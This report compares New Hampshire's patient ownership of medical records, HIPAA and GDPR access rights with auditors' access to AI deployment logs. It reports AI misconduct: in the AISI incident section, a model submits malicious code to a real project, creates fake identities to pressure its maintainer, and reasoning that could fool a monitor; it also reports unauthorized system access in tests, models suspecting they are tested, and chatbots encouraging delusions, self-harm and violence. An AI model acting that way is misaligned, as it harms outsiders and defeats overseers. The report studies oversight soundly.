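# Patient ownership of medical records as a model for auditors' access to AI deployment logs

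## What AI deployment logs contain and why auditors want them

Companies that develop AI systems, and businesses that build products on them, keep records called deployment logs of what those systems do in use. A log can hold what a person typed, what the system answered, which outside tools it called, the time, the model version and any safety flags. Outsiders who want to check a developer's safety claims seldom see these logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they mostly work from public information and public products. When a developer does open its files, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Could a right like the patient's right to a copy of a medical record give outside auditors these logs?

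The model for that right is the New Hampshire General Court's *Medical Records; Definitions*, a section of state law that makes the medical information in a provider's files the property of the patient, although the provider keeps the files. The patient, or a representative such as a lawyer, may have a copy on request.

In this report, the custodian is the body that stores a record and controls access to it, such as a hospital or an AI developer. The record subject is the person a record is about. In medicine this is the patient, and in a chatbot log it is the user or anyone else who appears in the conversation. An auditor is an independent, non-governmental body that checks a developer's claims or conduct. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to supervise developers.

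### One conversation, field by field

Suppose Maria uses a chatbot on a consumer plan. She writes that her brother Tom has been taking sleeping pills with whisky, and asks whether that is dangerous and which clinic near Concord could see him this week. The chatbot searches the web, warns her that the combination can slow breathing dangerously, and lists two clinics. A safety classifier (a program that scores conversations for signs of harm) marks the exchange as a possible self-harm case, and an employee reads it the next morning. The developer might then hold the following.

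| Field | What Maria's conversation leaves there | Whom or what it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Her question about Tom, the pills and the whisky | User and another person |
| Output | The warning and the two clinics | System, with Tom's details repeated |
| Hidden reasoning | A guess that Tom may be taking the pills on purpose | System and another person |
| Tool calls | A web search for clinics near Concord, with its results | System, user's likely location, the clinics |
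| Account data | Email address, plan, billing details | User |
| Model version and time | The exact model that answered, and when | System |
| Classifier scores | Self-harm, medium severity | System's safeguard, and by implication Maria or Tom |
| Human review notes | "Worried relative, no action," with the reviewer's initials | Developer's conduct, user, another person |

Maria is invented and the log is a composite, but developers mention most of these fields on their websites. In its data guide for software developers, OpenAI lists prompts, responses and classifier outputs among the contents of its abuse monitoring logs. It classes account details, usage statistics and billing separately, as system data. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers over both prompts and outputs and assigns each hit a harm category and a severity level. OpenAI also describes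 cases in which its staff may read flagged content. The note left by the staff member who reads it is an assumption, though a safe one.

Hidden reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model generates while working toward an answer. Users often see only a summary of it, or nothing. It can contain things nobody typed, like the guess about Tom.

Everything in the log except the account data and the model version concerns more than one party. Even an auditor interested only in the system therefore can't get what he needs if the information about people is removed. A self-harm score, for example, is hard to interpret without the sentence that triggered it, and that sentence is about Tom, who has never used the chatbot.

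### Who holds the logs

In consumer chat, the developer is the custodian of everything in the table, though users have some control. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user can delete a chat, but the company may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven.

When a business builds on a developer's model, several companies may hold parts of the record. A chain of clinics might build a symptom checker on an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends text to the model. The clinics know who the patient is, but the developer, which sees the text and the clinics' API account, may not know the patient's name unless the patient typed it. OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for most API use, and for some features it also stores "application state", such as a saved conversation that the product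 needs to continue. If the model calls a tool that another company runs, that company's policy governs the data it receives. An auditor who wanted all the records behind one bad answer might therefore have to ask three custodians. When a business instead buys a finished product for its staff, the employer can also influence how long chats are kept. Anthropic, for example, keeps employees' "incognito" chats for as long as the organization's settings provide.

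Zero data retention is a service setting under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. The customer may keep its own log, or no log of the conversation may exist. Even with this setting, OpenAI holds system data, retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and warns that certain features store content.

Zero data retention limits the developer's own safety work, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. The safety checks compatible with it examine each interaction separately, but some serious risks are visible only across several, such as when someone repeatedly probes a safeguard or an agent continues after its user has told it to stop. To detect these risks, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets automated systems search for patterns in content that stays on the customer's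 storage, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity but none of the text. An auditor who asked OpenAI for these logs would therefore find only a list of alerts, because the customer controls the conversations behind them.

Developers can also take the setting away. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for a specific customer's use of a model when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic went further with a policy, effective June 9, 2026, that required 30-day retention for organizations using its Mythos-class models. So whether a record exists depends partly on commercial terms, which have been changing.

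The remaining setting is the developer's own internal use. Staff run models, sometimes unreleased ones, to write code and do research, so the developer is at once the custodian, the customer and the company under audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that risks from this use "remain largely outside the scope" of current external checks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover internal use because a model can do harm even if it never reaches the public.

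### Which audit questions need logs

Many questions don't require deployment logs. An auditor with access to the model can test whether it will give dangerous instructions, whether its refusals withstand known tricks, and how many of a prepared set of harmful prompts a classifier misses. Testing is the better method for these questions because the auditor controls the input and can repeat it. Gomez and colleagues rate such tests as the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also the quickest to go out of date, since attackers keep finding new tricks.

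The rate of a harm in real use is the share of conversations of a given kind that are harmful. Tests also produce a rate, but only over scenarios the testers wrote. To estimate the rate in real use, an auditor has to sample ordinary conversations as well as flagged ones. A retention policy that keeps flagged conversations longest makes this harder because ordinary ones are deleted sooner.

Auditors also need logs to check whether a safeguard fired on a particular day. Testing can show that a self-harm classifier works on sample prompts, but only the log can show that it scored Maria's message and what happened next. Gomez and colleagues write that without incident records, interviews and similar evidence of daily operation, an audit can confirm that a control exists and has a sensible design, but not that it works in practice. Missed conversations are hard to find because the classifier doesn't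 flag them, so somebody has to read conversations that the system passed as harmless.

To establish what a developer knew, and when, an auditor also needs records from outside the deployment log. The log can show, to the minute, when a flag was raised and when a reviewer opened it. To find out whether the reviewer told anyone, the auditor has to check escalation threads, approval emails and decision logs, which Brundage and colleagues list among the things auditors may need.

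A company can also hold records without knowing what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a batch that the search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, so the company had held the evidence for months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

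### The AISI incident

The fullest public example of investigators working from transcripts comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alarm showed only that data was leaving. Staff learned the rest from the transcripts of 122 test runs, which they searched with automated tools and then read. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

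Those findings established what had happened, and in October *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined why. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), relies heavily on the model's hidden reasoning. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as simulated parts of the exercise. One reason was that the project's repository contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Mythos 5 often inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would leave the same file.

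The investigators also used the transcript to run an experiment. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from it. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, inserted statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample with 16 such insertions, even though it mostly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

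Järviniemi and colleagues call the reasoning text "crucial" to understanding the incident, but it comes from the model under investigation, and they have no clear way to verify it. Reasoning text can also mislead a safeguard. They note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's bad reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

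AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and left internet access on, and in August it could not tell how likely such behavior was outside tests. For the October report, the team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5 in 1%. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. The investigators could not say whether those models had become better behaved or just better at spotting a test. Logs of real use would help answer that question, though not completely, since some models state that they are in a simulation even when they aren't.

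All of these logs came from tests that AISI ran in its own research environment, and AISI did not have to ask a developer for customers' records. Even so, the two organizations agreed that only a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Real people appear in the transcripts, including the maintainer and other users of GitHub, which hosts the project. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the model had contacted.

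### Subject access and oversight access

If Maria asked the chatbot's developer for a copy of her conversation, she would be seeking subject access, the right to see or copy records about oneself. New Hampshire gives patients this right. An auditor who wants to know how often the chatbot mishandles questions about pills and alcohol needs thousands of conversations, perhaps including Maria's, from people who have never heard of the auditor. This requires oversight access, the power of an inspector, auditor or researcher to see records about other people without asking each of them. METR's review of the AISI transcripts is an example, although METR has access because AISI chose to share them.

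## How patient ownership with copy on request works

New Hampshire gives patients access to their own medical records by treating the information in them as the patient's property. The rule is in chapter 332-I of the state's statutes, the New Hampshire General Court's *Medical Records, Patient Information, and the Health Information Organization Corporation*, and it doesn't cover the paper or disks that hold the information.

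### What the New Hampshire statute gives

Clinics often hire outside companies to store their records and answer requests for copies. Under New Hampshire's current statute, information held by these companies is also the patient's property. In the New Hampshire General Court's version in force in 2022, the property clause covered only records in a provider's possession. Some websites still carry that older text, including copying fees that have since been repealed. The New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to record requests by health care providers* (2025) introduced the current wording, which took effect on September 13, 2025.

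The patient or a "requestor" may ask for the copy. A requestor can be the patient's personal representative, health care provider or lawyer, or someone with a valid power of attorney that covers the records. The list does not include researchers, insurers, inspectors or anyone with a role like an auditor's.

Under this definition, the patient is not a requestor. Both have a right to the copy, but the statute's price cap and deadline apply only to a requestor's requests. Read literally, the statute leaves a patient who asks for her own record to rely on federal law for a price limit and a deadline. A court might well apply the statute's cap and deadline to patients too, since it is hard to see why a lawyer should get better terms than the client. The difference may exist because federal law already limits what a provider may charge patients and their personal representatives, but not what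 it may charge a lawyer who asks with the patient's authorization.

A requestor pays at most $50 for an electronic copy, however long the record is. A provider that stores the record electronically must supply it electronically unless the requestor asks for paper. Paper costs up to $5 for the first page, 41 cents a page for the next 49, and 30 cents a page after that, so the limit for a 200-page record is $70.09. Under the 2022 text, that limit was $100. A requestor who wants something blacked out, such as HIV status or drug use, may have to pay up to $25 an hour for the labor.

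The provider has 30 days to deliver the copy. After that it is free, unless an outside event has made the records inaccessible. If the first copy is incomplete, anything the provider sends in response to follow-up requests is also free. When another provider requests a patient's records, the transfer must happen within 14 days at no cost.

These penalties have the advantage of needing no regulator or court, but they are tiny. A provider that misses the deadline loses at most $50 on an electronic copy. Free follow-up helps only someone who can tell that a piece is missing. A patient often can, because she remembers the scan or the appointment, but an auditor seeing a developer's logs for the first time has no such memory.

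### The list of who opened the record

Electronic record systems usually keep a list of the people who have opened each file. The statute calls this an audit trail and defines it as a chronological record of who accessed the file, when, and, if the information is available, which part they looked at. Under the statute, the trail "shall not be considered a part of a person's medical care." The legislature didn't explain that phrase, but it probably keeps the trail out of the medical information that the patient owns and may copy.

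The patient instead gets a limited report. The New Hampshire General Court's section on patient information lets her name one health care provider and a period within the previous three years. The report states whether that provider had access to her record, or that the available data are insufficient to tell. If the provider had access, the report also summarizes how much of the record was involved, as far as the data permit. Because she must name a provider, a patient can check a suspicion that her former husband, a nurse at the practice, has been reading her file, but she cannot ask who has been reading it if she has no one in mind.

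This report draws on "whatever audit trail of that record is then maintained," so a practice doesn't have to keep a trail for three years, or keep one at all. The section also exempts facilities covered by the state's bills of rights for patients of licensed facilities and for home care clients. The legislature was stricter about records that providers exchange through the state's health information organization, requiring the parties to log who accessed whose information, which part, and on what date.

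Federal law does not entitle patients to a report of everyone who has opened their electronic records either. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed such a report in 2011 but never adopted the proposal.

For AI logs, the audit-trail clause matters at least as much as the property clause. The audit trail shows what the custodian's staff did with a medical record and when, while the rest of the record is mostly about the patient. This makes the trail the closest thing in the file to what an auditor of an AI developer wants. In the log of Maria's conversation, the nearest equivalent is the time an employee opened the flagged chat and the note they left. New Hampshire gives the patient nearly all of her medical information, but only limited information about how the custodian's staff have used it.

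### The federal right behind the state one

Patients in any other state can demand most of what a New Hampshire patient can. New Hampshire makes its right to a copy subject to HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, patients throughout the country may inspect and copy their records (45 CFR 164.524).

The federal right covers what the rule calls the designated record set. This includes medical and billing records, an insurer's enrollment and claims records, and any other records the organization uses to make decisions about individuals. Patients have no right to see a hospital's quality reviews, safety investigations or business plans if the hospital doesn't use them to make decisions about those patients, even if the documents contain their details. So the federal right, like the state's audit-trail clause, tends to leave out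 the records in which a custodian examines its own work.

The rule also excludes a therapist's separately kept notes of counseling sessions and material a provider compiles in anticipation of a lawsuit. A provider may refuse access if a health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, though the patient may then ask for a second professional to review the refusal. The New Hampshire clause has no exceptions, so if a therapist's notes count as medical information in a medical record, the patient owns them but still can't get a copy.

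At present a provider has 30 days to answer a request and may take another 30 if it explains the delay in writing. It may charge a reasonable fee based on the cost of copying labor, supplies and postage. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS issued a new rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing it. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) gives the new deadline as 15 calendar days, with one 30-day extension.

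Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* that patients will pay nothing to inspect a record in person, or to view or download it through a patient portal, a personal health app or a certified software interface. Providers that charge for other copies will have to post their prices. They may not use an identity check that hinders patients when an easier one is practicable. The HHS rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, and providers have until July 19, 2027 to comply.

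| | New Hampshire, for a requestor | HIPAA today, for the patient | HIPAA from July 19, 2027, for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days, or 14 if another provider asks | 30 days | 15 days |
| Extension | None, except for outside events | One, of 30 days | One, of 30 days |
| Electronic copy | At most $50, free to another provider | Reasonable fee based on cost | Free through a portal or app |
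| Late copy | Free | Patient may complain to HHS | Patient may complain to HHS |
| Incomplete copy | Follow-up is free | Patient may complain to HHS | Patient may complain to HHS |

Gayed notes that a state's deadline applies when it is shorter than the federal one. A provider that uses the new federal extension will have 45 days in all, but a New Hampshire requestor will still be able to insist on a copy within 30 days and will pay nothing if it comes later. Without an extension, the federal deadline of 15 days will apply because it is shorter than the state's 30.

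### Who owns the record elsewhere

Health Information & the Law's *Who Owns Medical Records* (2015) compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia and found a patient-ownership rule only in New Hampshire. In 21 states, a statute or regulation made the hospital or the physician the owner. It found no ownership rule in the other 28 states or the District. The comparison is more than ten years old and leaves out rules that apply only to smaller groups, such as chiropractors or nursing homes.

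New Hampshire differs less than it appears to from the 21 states where providers own the records, because the laws often cover different things. Wyoming's regulation gives the provider ownership of "the paper, microfilm, or data storage unit" and directs physicians to make the pertinent information available when a patient asks in a signed letter. New Hampshire gives the patient ownership of the information and leaves the paper with the provider, so one legislature could enact both rules without contradiction.

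In a state without a statute, the courts may have decided who owns medical records. Health Information & the Law mentions a 1935 Michigan decision that X-ray negatives belonged to the physician who made them, and a 2010 Illinois decision that medical records were the physician's property. These ownership rules don't determine whether a patient can get a copy. A patient in Georgia, where the provider owns all the records, has the same right to a copy under HIPAA as a patient in Vermont, where the comparison found no ownership rule.

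Without a statute like HIPAA to rely on, courts in Canada and Australia reached opposite results on patients' access to their records. In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), a patient in New Brunswick had asked her doctor, Elizabeth McInerney, for her complete file. McInerney copied her own notes but withheld reports from other doctors, saying they belonged to those doctors. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring her to provide the reports.

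The court accepted that the doctor owns the physical record, but based the patient's right of access on the doctor-patient relationship. Patients confide in a doctor so that the doctor will use the information for their benefit. This puts the doctor under a fiduciary duty, the duty of someone in a position of trust to act in good faith for the other person. The court held that this duty includes giving patients access to their records. A patient may therefore see and copy any information in the record that the doctor considered in giving advice or treatment, no matter who wrote it. A doctor who reasonably believes that access would harm the patient may refuse, but must justify the refusal if the patient goes to court.

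In *Breen v. Williams* (1996), Julie Breen sought records from a surgeon who had treated her for complications from silicone breast implants. She wanted them for a claim against the manufacturer in the United States. The surgeon offered to release them if she gave up any claim against him. She refused and asked the courts to declare that she had a right to the records. The High Court of Australia held unanimously that she had no such right.

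Breen's lawyers had argued from contract, property and fiduciary duty. The property argument failed because the documents were the surgeon's and the judges did not accept that she owned the information in them. The court also declined to follow McInerney on fiduciary duty. In Australian law, such a duty forbids certain conduct, such as profiting from a conflict of interest, but doesn't require positive acts such as showing a patient her file. The Australian Parliament later gave patients access to private doctors' records by extending the Privacy Act in 2000.

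In both cases the doctor owned the paper records, and neither court ruled for the patient on the ground that the patient owned the information. The courts disagreed about what duty a doctor owes a patient. Anyone who wants to apply the Canadian reasoning to another kind of custodian would have to find a comparable duty, and declaring that the record subject owns the data would not create one.

### What the word "property" adds

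People who favor ownership expect it to give patients more than a copy of their records. Hospitals, insurers and data companies make money from patients' information, and an owner could refuse to take part or ask for a share. Mark Hall, a law professor, made a more practical case in *Property, Privacy, and the Pursuit of Interconnected Electronic Medical Records* (2010). An American patient's records are scattered among hospitals, clinics and pharmacies, and none of these providers has much reason to pay to combine them. Hall argued that if patients held rights they could license, intermediaries could earn money by assembling complete records on their behalf.

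Barbara Evans, also a law professor, argued in *Much Ado About Data Ownership* (2011) that ownership would leave patients with about the same protections they already have. Owners do not have absolute control. A government can take land for a road against the owner's wishes as long as it pays, and it could likewise authorize research on data that patients own. Federal privacy rules already work similarly, requiring consent by default but making exceptions for uses that lawmakers consider important enough.

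Evans also pointed out that raw records are of little use to researchers until the custodian has converted, cleaned and linked them. Owning the information doesn't entitle the patient to that work. Similarly, an auditor who receives deployment logs of millions of conversations may learn little from them without the developer's search tools or an explanation of what the safety scores mean.

Jorge Contreras, another legal scholar, thought ownership would do harm. American courts have generally refused to treat facts as property, and in *The False Promise of Health Data Ownership* (2019) he urged lawmakers not to make an exception for health facts. A property right would let each patient veto any use of their data, which would burden medical research and public health work. He preferred rules against particular misuses.

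Patients in New Hampshire already have the title that the advocates want for everyone, so we can test these claims by checking whether those patients can do what owners normally do.

A patient in any state can sell her own copy of her records, and the chapter gives her no special right to sell. It prohibits releasing or using "patient identifiable" medical information for sales or marketing without written authorization. HIPAA also requires the patient's authorization for most marketing and most sales of records. Because the state's ban covers only identifiable information, it appears not to restrict trade in records stripped of names and similar details. The chapter gives the patient no share of the proceeds.

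The owner also cannot have the provider's copy destroyed, because nothing in the chapter gives her that power. Other rules set the provider's duties to keep and dispose of records. Under HIPAA she may ask for a correction, but the provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete.

A patient has only limited power to keep others from seeing her records. The chapter lets patients opt out of sharing their information through the health information organization. It also prohibits providers from revealing confidential information without consent, except when the law provides for disclosure or when it is needed to protect the patient's welfare or the public interest. Providers in New Hampshire, as elsewhere, may share records for treatment and payment without asking the patient, and inspectors have their own powers to access them.

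HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, but under the chapter a patient can sue a provider that breaks the rules on marketing and fundraising. If she wins, she gets at least $1,000 for each violation plus her legal costs. This remedy resembles an owner's, but it comes from separate sections of the chapter and doesn't depend on the property clause, so any state could enact it without declaring patients the owners of their records.

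The clause might still matter in unusual disputes. For example, if a storage company withheld records because a clinic hadn't paid its bill, the patient could argue that the company was holding her property. The chapter doesn't settle whether a court would order the company to release the records because she owns them, or only because she has a right to a copy.

New Hampshire's example mostly supports the skeptics. Patients' access depends on the provisions that set who may request a record, what it includes, how soon the copy must arrive and how much it may cost. A legislature seeking similar access to AI logs could copy those provisions and omit the property clause.

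### How well access works in practice

A right to a copy also depends on the people who answer the requests, and researchers have found that many of them get the rules wrong. For *Assessment of US Hospital Compliance With Regulations for Patients' Requests for Medical Records* (2018), Carolyn Lye and colleagues collected request forms from 83 top-ranked US hospitals, then made telephone calls that simulated a patient's inquiry. All 83 hospitals said on the telephone that they could release the entire record, but only 44 offered that option on the form.

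Prices varied just as much. Federal guidance at the time recommended a flat fee of $6.50 for records kept electronically, an option that Gayed says the new rule replaces. Lye and colleagues found 48 hospitals that charged more. The highest price was $541.50 for a 200-page record, more than ten times what New Hampshire now lets a provider charge for an electronic copy. At least seven hospitals gave processing times longer than their states allowed. The callers did not make real requests, so the study measured what hospitals said they would do.

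Deven McGraw and colleagues studied real requests that patients had sent to 51 providers and surveyed nearly 3,000 institutions by telephone. In *Health Care Provider Compliance with the HIPAA Right of Individual Access* (2019), they concluded that more than half of providers were out of compliance. A common failure was refusing to send the record in the form the patient had asked for, such as by email. The team worked for Ciitizen, a company that collected records on patients' behalf. Ciitizen had a commercial interest in showing that access was difficult, but it also had more practice than most in requesting records.

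Both studies describe a period before active federal enforcement. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, started a Right of Access Initiative in 2019 in response to what Quarles' *Summer May Be Winding Down, But the HIPAA Right of Access Initiative* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, calls a "widespread failure" to provide timely access. By July 2022 the office had concluded 38 cases. It announced 11 of them that month, with payments from $3,500 to $240,000, according to Clark Hill's *With Recent Settlements, HHS OCR's HIPAA Right of Access Initiative* (2022). The payments totaled $626,000, an average of about $57,000, and tended to be larger for longer delays.

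Since then the office has added 17 cases in about four years. HHS (2025) announced the 54th, against Concentra, an occupational health company based in Texas, in December 2025. The patient said that he had made six requests and waited more than a year, and Concentra paid $112,500, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*. HHS (2026) announced the 55th, a settlement with the California eye care provider Azul Vision, on August 27, 2026. Azul Vision paid $50,000, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Azul Vision Settles HIPAA Right of Access Case for $50,000* (2026), and accepted two years of monitoring, according to Hall Render's *OCR Reaches 55th HIPAA Right of Access Settlement* (2026).

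Law firms read the new case as a sign of continued enforcement, but Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, notes that the office's settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half. Azul Vision was the office's first access settlement of 2026. The number of penalties doesn't measure how many patients wait too long, because the office may resolve a complaint without a penalty and many patients presumably never complain. But with 55 penalties in seven years across all the country's hospitals, clinics and insurers, a provider has little reason to expect one.

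Both of the latest cases began when a patient who knew that a record existed complained that it hadn't arrived. New Hampshire patients whose providers ignore their requests rely on the same federal process as patients in any other state, a complaint to the Office for Civil Rights, because the chapter's right to sue covers marketing and fundraising but not access.

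## Whether AI users could stand in the patient's place

A patient in New Hampshire can demand a copy of her record because it is about her. Deployment logs are not about the auditor, so the auditor would have to get them through someone with a better claim, such as the user who typed the conversation, a business customer that built a product on the model, or a regulator acting for the public. The user is most like the patient, and researchers have already obtained some logs from users.

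### What users own and what they can download

Formally, users own their conversations. Under OpenAI's terms, users keep whatever rights they have in what they type, and OpenAI assigns them any rights it has in the answers. Anthropic's consumer terms do much the same. Google tells users that their content remains theirs and that it won't claim ownership of original content its AI generates for them.

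These clauses are mainly about copyright. They let a user publish a story that the chatbot wrote, but the developer keeps the log and a license to use its contents. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The chat logs of 20 million users were included in the bankruptcy sale, according to *AI Weekly*, a bulletin from the US privacy group EPIC.

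ChatGPT users can download a copy of their chat history and account data from the settings page without making a formal request, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Claude has a similar export tool, and Gemini users can download their data through Google Takeout, Google's general download service.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, with an explanation of why the company has it, who receives it and how long it will stay on file. Article 20 lets them take the data they provided in a machine-readable format and move it to another organization. In the United States, such rights depend on the state. New Hampshire's consumer privacy act, in force since January 2025, entitles Maria to a portable copy of her data, though a company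 may withhold trade secrets.

### What an export leaves out

An export mostly contains what the user could already see on screen. The table shows which fields of Maria's log she could probably get from an ordinary export and, if she lived in the EU, from an Article 15 request.

| Field | Ordinary export | Article 15 request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output | Yes | Yes |
| Account data | Yes | Yes |
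| Tool calls | Sometimes, in part | Where they reveal something about her |
| Time and model version | Time, and sometimes the model | Time, but perhaps not the model |
| Hidden reasoning | At most the summary she saw | Arguable |
| Classifier scores | No | Probably |
| Human review notes | No | Probably, without the reviewer's name |

The last column is partly a prediction from cases about other kinds of records. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. An employee's note that Maria is a "worried relative" looks similar. In 2023, the same court held that a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but normally not their names.

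A chatbot user in Lisbon may be able to find out more about how a custodian's staff handled her record than a patient in Concord, New Hampshire, who must name a provider to learn anything from the audit trail. But a developer may withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people, and it would probably argue that exact classifier scores help users evade the classifier. Article 20 wouldn't help her get the scores, because European regulators don't count a company's own inferences as data the user provided.

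A California lawsuit shows why the missing fields matter. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. According to her complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day and decided that the suspension was a mistake. An ordinary export from the man's account would contain his chats but not the flag or the reviewer's decision, which are the two entries an auditor of OpenAI's safeguards would most want to see.

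### Directing a copy to someone else

Under HIPAA, a patient can share her record with an outsider in two ways. She can sign an authorization, which allows but doesn't require the provider to give the record to a named recipient. Under a 2009 statute, she can also require the provider to send an electronic copy to a person of her choice.

In 2013 HHS extended this second right to records in other formats, such as paper, and in 2016 it said that the capped fee for patients also applied when the copy went to a third party. Ciox Health, a company that answers record requests for hospitals, sued. In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal judge in Washington struck down both extensions. Patients could still direct an electronic copy of an electronic record to someone else, but the capped fee no longer applied to that copy. A patient can avoid much of the ruling's effect by requesting her own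 copy at the capped fee and forwarding it.

Chatbot users, like patients, can export their own data for free and give it to an auditor. Getting the developer to send it to the auditor is harder. In its policy on civil requests for user data, OpenAI directs users to their own access tools and expects outsiders to serve valid legal papers, such as a subpoena. In the EU, a user may ask a developer under Article 20 of the GDPR to send data directly to another organization, but only where this is technically feasible. California lets consumers appoint an agent to request their data. An auditor could in principle act as the agent for thousands of users, much as a lawyer can request a patient's records in New Hampshire, though each user would have to sign up.

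Auditors may come to depend more on users' cooperation. OpenAI has said that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that nobody else can read them, "even OpenAI". Automated systems would still look for safety problems, and the most serious cases might reach a small team of reviewers. But for most conversations, the user would hold the only readable copy, so an auditor could get it only from the user.

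### Donated logs and "delusional spirals"

Researchers have already used donated logs to study a harm that developers' published figures barely describe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a user developed delusional beliefs over long exchanges with a chatbot, often with its encouragement. The researchers obtained the logs of 19 users, one of whom had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some users or relatives responded to a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI.

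The team read through the logs and drew up 28 codes, which are labels for things a message may contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions and found that 77.9% matched the majority of human raters, though the rate was far lower for some codes. Two researchers also read every message Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and they rejected 51 of the 133 marked as violent.

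The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations tended to go on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged it or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 9.9% of the time.

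The paper gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged thoughts of violence toward others as 33.3% in one passage and 17% in another. The lower figure may be a slip, since 16.7% is the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

For nine of the 19 users, the researchers couldn't work out which model the user had been talking to. An auditor checking whether a developer had fixed the problem in a newer model would need that information, and the developer has it.

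Donated logs also make good test material. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviors typical of the spirals. An auditor could run such tests with only model access from the developer, and the scenarios would be more realistic than invented ones.

Other collections rely on people who weren't necessarily harmed. WildChat's creators built a dataset of about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. ShareGPT was an open collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. It was withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other personal details, according to Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*.

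### Why donations can't show how common a harm is

The 19 logs are not a sound basis for estimating how often chatbots draw people into delusions. The donors came forward because they or their relatives believed that a chatbot had caused harm, and the team excluded logs with no apparent evidence of delusions. Moore and colleagues do not claim that the sample is representative.

Dropping the exclusion wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people. If one in 1,000 harmed users donates a log, and one in a million of the others does, an auditor receives about 10 harmful logs and 100 harmless ones. Harm then appears in about 9% of donations, roughly 900 times the true rate. If a newspaper story prompts ten times as many harmed users to donate, the figure rises to 50%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. To correct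 for this, the auditor would need to know how likely each group is to donate, and can't learn that from donations alone.

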